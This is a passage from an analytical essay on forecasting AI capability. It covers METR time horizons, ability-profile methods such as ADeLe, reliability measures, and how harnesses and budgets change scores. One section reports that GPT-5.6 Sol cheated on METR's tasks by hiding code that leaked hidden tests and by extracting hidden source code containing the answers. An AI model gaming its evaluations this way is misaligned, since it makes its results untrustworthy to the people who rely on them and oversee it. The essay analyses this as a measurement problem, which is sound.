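|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
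| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR has revised its tasks twice since then. METR (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build much longer ones as models improved. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long, up from 14. On 20 November it published a second update, with a new suite called TH2.

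| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | recent models | about 3.6 months (reported) | 10 times |

The choice of starting year changes the estimated growth rate far more than the first revision of the tasks did. With the same tasks and models, a forecaster who measures the trend from 2019 expects horizons to grow less than fourfold in a year, while one who measures it from 2024 expects them to grow seventeenfold.

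The January figures also predate METR's (2026) March correction of a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.6's horizon, for example, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the rate since 2023.

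The statistical uncertainty is much larger. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the same rate. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, was narrower, running from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes around an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes.

The intervals widen because METR can set an upper limit only with tasks that a model fails, and it is running out of tasks that the best models fail. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12 hours literally because the suite has few very long tasks and METR has often guessed their human completion times instead of measuring them. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only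 four of them reliably. David Rein, another METR researcher, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Cotra still came to think her January forecast was much too conservative. She had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached about half that in February. The direction of change can be clear even when the exact horizon is very uncertain, which is especially likely when a model solves so many of the hardest tasks.

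The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, that some are more open-ended, and that models did worse on work that needs judgement. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are third-hand, and he gives no uncertainty interval for either.

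If the estimates of a 40-hour horizon for Astra are about right, progress is well ahead of the original forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. That is about two doublings from 40 hours. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, systems would reach it in spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and in late 2027 even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

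### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained three very different estimates. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol put hidden code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

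METR usually counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest estimate is close to METR's value for Opus 4.6. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the highest as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the rate since 2023. The upper end of the interval around the middle estimate is more than five working years.

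Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, which is usually what someone giving it work cares about. If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means. Harding and Sharadin define capability in terms of success when the model attempts the task, which seems to favour discarding the runs in which it cheated instead.

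If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it could not solve honestly, discarding those attempts leaves a disproportionate share that it found easy, and the resulting estimate of 71 hours is too high. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. So I think the usual treatment is the most useful of the three for forecasting, provided we read the result as a measure of rule-following work, not as the limit of what the model can do.

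The suite has too few long tasks to support the higher estimates anyway. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a horizon of 71 or 270 hours comes almost entirely from extending the fitted curve. METR had reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only as "at least 16 hours".

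METR does not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement of Sol. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different wording might have produced a different spread between the three numbers.

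### Converting index points into hours

METR tests only some models, and its older suite gives little information beyond about 16 hours. Some forecasters therefore estimate horizons from Epoch's index, the ECI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports their rule of thumb. Among the models METR had tested, a gain of about five index points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. As a formula,

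new 80% horizon = old 80% horizon × 2^(gain in ECI points / 5)

Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. By this rule, a model ten points higher on the index would have an 80% horizon of 16 hours. Epoch's trend of 14 points a year converts to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That is almost exactly METR's doubling time since 2023, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the rule was derived from models with known horizons.

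Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used a conversion of this kind to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He started from Anthropic's internal capability index, so the five-point rule, which uses Epoch's scale, doesn't directly apply.

Converting the index to hours magnifies its errors. The top models' index values are uncertain by about three points in each direction, enough to multiply or divide the estimated horizon by 1.5. The index also includes mathematics and image tests, so a model that is unusually good at software will have a longer horizon than the formula predicts. For horizons much longer than METR's older tasks, forecasters had no measurements to check the formula against.

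Naam mainly objects that converted horizons are dozens of times longer than the tasks AI reliably completes inside OpenAI and Google. Whether test results predict performance in real work is a separate question, but his comparison is a good reason not to treat a converted horizon as an observation.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

The conversion and METR's own curve both assume that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human completion time doubles. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the use of human time early on. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. One of the tasks, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. People spend some of their time on such a task reading and typing, which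 hardly slow a model down.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, using results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He fitted a flexible curve instead. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His revised horizons also better predicted results he had held back from the fit.

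Models crossed most of the flat stretch between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40, so some of the rapid growth in that period may have required less improvement than it seems. The flat stretch doesn't explain the later growth, which occurred on the part of the scale where Fithian finds the relation close to linear. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half months, though the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 makes the exact rate unreliable.

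His result also means that five index points per doubling must be an average. If difficulty barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small gain in general capability should produce several doublings in task length within that range and far fewer outside it.

### Whose hours and which tasks?

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most sweeping criticism, arguing that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers and used contrived tasks.

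METR's figures partly support his complaint about the participants. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, METR had 286 successful attempts for 104 tasks, fewer than three per task on average. Most participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR's own comparison of contractors with maintainers shows that different people would have produced different times. Using only successful attempts may introduce another bias, since people who give up on a long task might have needed more time than those who finish.

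Kwa and colleagues say that even if their measurements of task length were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead in under a decade to AI that can complete many tasks lasting days or weeks. A tenfold overestimate equals 3.3 doublings, so it would delay any milestone by almost two years if the doubling time is seven months, or by one year if it is 3.6 months. This assumes that the measurements are off by about the same factor at every task length. If METR overestimates the times of its longest tasks more than those of its shortest, the growth rate is wrong too, which is why guessed times for the long tasks are worrying.

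Much of Witkin's evidence about the tasks comes from METR itself. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that automatic scoring leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of their tasks involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. Lee makes a similar point about real workplaces, where tasks depend on one another, goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. At every length, METR's suite has a larger share of clean, self-contained tasks than ordinary work does, so a system with a four-hour horizon on the suite may not have the same horizon on the tasks in someone's job.

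Kwa and colleagues at METR tested how much "messiness" affects performance by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. Repeating the analysis on the software issues in SWE-bench Verified also showed exponential growth in the length of task models could complete, with an even shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's time estimates reflect the speed of experienced maintainers and so understate how long the easier issues would take a contractor.

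These results make Witkin's "almost nothing" too strong. They suggest that messiness shortens horizons without stopping their growth, at least for the mild messiness that an automatically scored task can contain. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the work needed to automate software engineering jobs.

The measure is also weakened by the small number of tasks at each length. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks lasting a few hours, many of them cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six in the two-to-four-hour range. The article speculates that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in cybersecurity, and argues that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR gives less weight to groups of similar tasks, and the tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1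 should make the estimates less sensitive to any one group. However, the suite still consists mostly of software problems, so it isn't a representative sample of work.

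## Capability as a profile of separate abilities

METR's method gives very different results outside software. In July 2025, METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks from several domains and found doubling times from about 2.5 to 17 months. Over a year, the fastest of these rates multiplies a horizon by about 28 and the slowest by 1.6.

The horizons themselves also differ between kinds of task. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting what is on the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI* cites OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People took a median of 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best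 systems of the day succeeded little more than 40% of the time. Yet AI systems could already find information quickly in texts that would take most people days to read.

If two domains improve at the same rate, a domain whose horizon is 40 to 100 times lower is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. That is a delay of three to four years if horizons double every seven months, or about a year and a half to two years if they double every 3.6 months. A forecaster can add this delay to the software forecast. If the rates differ, the delay keeps changing and each domain needs its own trend line. METR describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, but their doubling times range from 2.5 to 17 months, which is too wide for one fixed delay to work everywhere.

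### Many systems or one uneven system

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published an early forecast that did not use a general level of capability. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of systems, each built for a bounded task, including the task of developing new systems. Together, the systems could eventually do anything people wanted, without any one of them being a general agent. On this view, a forecaster should ask when each service will arrive.

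Developers have since moved far from Drexler's picture. They train one model on a broad range of data and use it for translation, programming, chemistry and much else. Companies still build products for single jobs, which partly fits his picture, by giving a general model the tools and instructions for each job. But these products now mostly share the same underlying model, so an improvement to it can improve many of them at once.

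The unevenness that Drexler expected between systems now exists within a single system. A model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at operating a web browser, and its average score doesn't show which tasks it does well.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method for measuring abilities separately. It uses the same 18 scales to describe what a task requires and what a model can do.

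Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge of different fields, from formal science to everyday life. The other two cover how unusual a question is and its "volume", which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to answer it. Both features make a question harder without requiring more of any particular ability.

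Volume is close to METR's measure of difficulty, as the ADeLe Team points out in a 2026 note. The team argues that one dimension explains and predicts much less than several. In its own note, METR mentions but does not explain a case where task length seems not to predict success. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, and a model's success rate.

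The first step in ADeLe is to rate each question on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5+. A rubric describes each level with three examples. For example, in a well-known test of social understanding, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket may rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

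The second step is to find the model's level on each scale. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. In simplified form, it is

P(success) = σ(k(a − d))

Here *d* is the demand, *a* is the model's ability, *k* determines how steeply success falls as demand rises, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier equations. A model's ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

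Epoch AI's index uses an equation of the same form but infers difficulty from the scores of many models. ADeLe takes difficulty from the rubric, so adding a new model doesn't change the abilities measured for the others. The mix of questions also matters less. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. If an evaluator included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, Llama's average score would fall below 40%, but its measured ability would still be 4.3.

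The third step is to compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new task. Here are two imaginary models and one task.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Task demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science knowledge | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Modelling other minds | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average ability | 4 | 4 | |

Suppose the ability with the smallest margin over its demand decides the outcome, and *k* is 1.5. Model A is one level short in logic, so its chance of success is σ(−1.5), or about 18%. Model B's smallest margin is one level, so its chance is σ(1.5), or about 82%. If the task required level 4 in science and level 2 in logic, the predictions would swap. An index that recorded only the average would give both models the same chance on both tasks.

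### How well the profiles predict success

The rule about the smallest margin is only an illustration. For each AI model, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on questions the model has already attempted. The forest uses the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly.

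They tested this on 15 models and 63 tasks against two rival predictors, a random forest that used a numerical summary of the words in each question and a small Llama model they had fine-tuned to predict success from the full text. The table shows how often each method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

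| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks the ratings are no better than the fine-tuned Llama at distinguishing successes from failures, but they took only four seconds per model to train, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The ratings have a clearer advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where their probabilities differed from actual success rates by 3.7 percentage points on average. The other methods were off by more than 11 points.

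For o1, the most accurate model in the test, most of this advantage disappears. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predictions from the ratings scored 0.71 and those from the fine-tuned Llama 0.70, although the ratings still gave much more accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions, and some of o1's abilities were already above 5, where there is little data. This is a serious limitation for forecasters, who care most about the strongest systems. The 15 models are now at least two generations old, and the ADeLe Team has called for new versions for newer models and agents.

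ADeLe also predicts how an existing model will do on a new task, but forecasters usually want to know about a model that doesn't exist yet. They have to project its abilities first, and those abilities don't all seem to grow for the same reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logic, quantitative problems, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested the last of these. So a forecaster who expects bigger models should predict a different profile from one who expects more training in reasoning, even if they agree on the next index value.

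### What benchmarks measure

The ratings can also show whether a benchmark tests the ability it is meant to test. Its questions should vary widely in how much of that ability they demand, and they shouldn't depend heavily on other abilities. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable skill in several other areas. TimeQA is meant to test reasoning about time, but its questions cover such a narrow range of demand on this ability that scores on it reveal little about how good a model is.

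The ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks is said to measure and the abilities it does measure. The two lists overlapped most for SciBench, where 40% of the abilities on either list appeared on both. For nine other benchmarks, they didn't overlap at all. A benchmark with no overlap can still require the abilities it is said to measure, because every question can require plenty of reasoning without the benchmark separating good reasoners from better ones.

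Building a profile from one benchmark per ability is risky because a benchmark's name may not accurately describe what it measures. A low score on a "reasoning" benchmark, for example, might reflect missing knowledge. Differences in what tests demand may also explain some of the disagreement over whether AI can reason at all. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), a summary of the version of the ADeLe study published in *Nature* that April, attributes the contradictory claims to tests that require very different levels of the same abilities.

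### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a profile of separate abilities to define AGI, by which it means an AI whose thinking skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus.

The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of factor analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests designed for people and give each ability up to 10 percentage points, with a total of 100% meaning AGI. They specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time.

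| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The paper scores no later model, so the 57% describes a system from August 2025 and not today's best.

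The profile does not support a forecast based on extrapolating the total. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that rate it would gain the remaining 43 points by early 2029. But 23 of those 43 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4. The forecast therefore depends on these three abilities starting to improve, because the other seven can't score more than 10 points each to make up the difference.

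The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which gives GPT-5's total as 58%, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets a strength in one ability offset a weakness in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, GPT-5 would get zero because it scored zero on memory storage. The arithmetic mean suits someone who wants to know how many abilities have reached a human level, while the geometric mean is a better guide if a job needs all ten.

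Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for this reason. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would earn nine points for speed and lose only ten for memory storage, though it could retain nothing new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the point. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile alongside the total.

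Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about workarounds that hide a weakness, such as making up for poor long-term memory by putting large amounts of text into the model's context window, the text it can consider at once. They consider this costly and think it will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Whether a workaround should count depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its harness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a related gap in the definition, which doesn't state whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

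The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, also describe AI on several scales, but experts assign the levels by judgement. The ADeLe Team prefers its own approach because it can check whether its scales predict real results, though it accepts that the OECD's is simpler and useful to policymakers. Expert judgement can also cover abilities that don't have good tests yet. The drawback for forecasters is that a change in level may reflect a change in the experts' views as well as in the systems.

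### The case for a single index

A profile takes more work to produce than an index. ADeLe requires a model's answers to individual questions, so Zhou and colleagues had to run every model themselves and covered 15. Ho and colleagues could use published averages for Epoch's index and covered 179. Time horizons by domain require human completion times for each new kind of task. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller set of questions gives nearly the same profiles, which reduces the work for new models. It doesn't help with old models that evaluators can no longer run, which a trend line must also include.

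Supporters of an index can also argue that Epoch's single number accounts for about 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, leaving little for separate abilities to explain. The ADeLe results lend this some support, since a predictor using only six of the scales did about as well as one using all of them. But that predictor still used six scales rather than one, and even a small share of the variation can determine whether a model succeeds at a particular task.

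The ADeLe Team's stronger answer is that statistical methods of this kind can only detect abilities on which the models differ. An ability that every model has, or that every model lacks, adds no variation. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so comparing the two would not reveal this ability, even though it could determine whether a system can do a job for months.

Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, though the team also thinks these two claims are inconsistent. Models are jagged in comparison with people, and if they all share the same strengths and weaknesses, a single number could still describe most of the differences between them. That number would be useful for ranking models but not for judging how close any of them is to replacing a person, because that depends on the weaknesses they share.

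## Capability as what systems do in use

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a technology like AI has its impact when people turn better methods into applications and those applications spread through the economy. Each of these stages has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Benchmarks measure only the methods, so a forecaster who uses the trend in test scores to date an economic transformation ignores the slower work of building applications and spreading them. If this is right, even a complete profile of a model's abilities would leave out most of what determines its effects.

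Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages and matches each with a kind of evidence.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | large language models | benchmarks |
| Products and applications | AI code editors | uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys |
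| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic indicators |

In this scheme, "capability" belongs to the first row alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that models are improving quickly. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they expect slow effects even if this continues. They also warn that readers who warmed to the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same logic, a breakthrough shouldn't count against the thesis. The drawback is that hardly any benchmark result could refute it, so the evidence has to come from the other three rows.

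The causes of delay differ from stage to stage. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different, so someone has to build a product that helps with that work. Users then have to learn to work with it. Finally, organisations and laws have to change, which Narayanan compares to the electrification of factories. He uses radiology to show how little ability alone may determine about AI's effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outdo them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doesn't think this is because of anything radiologists still do better than AI.

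Unlike electric motors, which factories had to buy and install, a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference, but they think it removes one bottleneck among many and has probably made adoption only slightly faster.

### Succeeding every time

A strong model can make a poor product if it doesn't do equally well on every attempt. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they divided reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches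 its success, and safety is how little harm its failures do.

To measure the consistency of results, they run each task several times and calculate

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Suppose two agents both average 80% on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 and always fails the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The second has an 80% chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. If a customer picks a task at random and gives it to each agent five times, the first has an 80% chance of getting it right every time. The second has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵), although it will almost certainly get it right at least once. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

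Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks involving web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Newer models were much more accurate, but over 24 months overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they are no better at recognising which of their answers are wrong. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model has more ways of attempting each task.

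The team designed these measures to be independent of accuracy, which limits what a forecaster can conclude from them. An agent that fails a task every time scores 1 for consistency on that task. If its successor solves the task half the time, the score falls to 0, even though the successor is more useful. So reliability scores can stay flat while the number of tasks that an agent gets right on every run grows steeply. That number depends on both accuracy and consistency, and it is closer to what an employer needs to know. Most models also scored near the maximum for coping with failing tools and changed formats, so those scores have little room to rise. The study used one harness per benchmark, and its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.5, so the findings may not apply to Astra.

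How reliable an AI system must be at a task depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output. They think this is how coding assistants became popular despite making mistakes. If nobody reviews the output, one task in ten goes wrong. A forecast of how many people will use AI can therefore assume lower reliability than a forecast of how many tasks AI will do alone.

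### The harness

A model's measured capability can also change while the model stays the same. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, argues that benchmarks can overstate deployed capability because they favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade, but can also understate it because evaluators often run them on small budgets. The paper recommends studying a few long, messy, real tasks in depth alongside benchmarks. Such studies can reveal details missing from a score, although they cover too few cases to produce a trend line.

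A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly at the benchmark's puzzle games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in ChatGPT. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without retraining, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

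When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported its ARC-AGI-3 results for the standard harness and the one adapted to OpenAI's models on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these scores.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapted harness at no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Its best run with the adapted harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

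ARC Prize uses the 62.7% to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the 99.9% to show how well Astra does with the features OpenAI designed for it. OpenAI recommends the second kind of test because it best matches how people use its products. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a large improvement over Sol.

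Some harnesses may suit only one task. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that outsiders couldn't tell whether the harness would work as well on other complex software. Astra's gains seem more likely to carry over to ordinary work because they came from better memory, which is useful in almost any long task.

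### The budget

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) stress that every model works on the same problems, autonomously and with the same budget. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

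Epoch tested five models, and only a pre-release version of Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for a score of 3%. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and over all attempts Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
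| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch still gives 3% as Astra's score, because the extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules. Someone who wants to know whether AI can solve such problems at all would count five solved problems. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Most of the extra money went on 172 attempts at other problems, all of which failed.

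The benchmark's $300 limit would have ruled out every solution to the last three problems. But the budget per attempt explains only part of the difference, because Astra failed in at least half of its attempts at those three. At the success rates in the table, one attempt at each problem with a budget of $1,400 should produce about three solutions (1 + 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ⅓). Solving all five takes repeated attempts. An airline can't process refunds that way, but the method works well in mathematics when a computer can recognise a correct proof, since a conjecture needs only one.

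Even five may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because it had to write its proofs in Lean as well as find them. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### Release

Companies can use their models before releasing them. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on 1 August that its unreleased model Astra had made ten mathematical advances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the September release, which started with a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A trend line based on release dates therefore places Astra's abilities at least a month too late.

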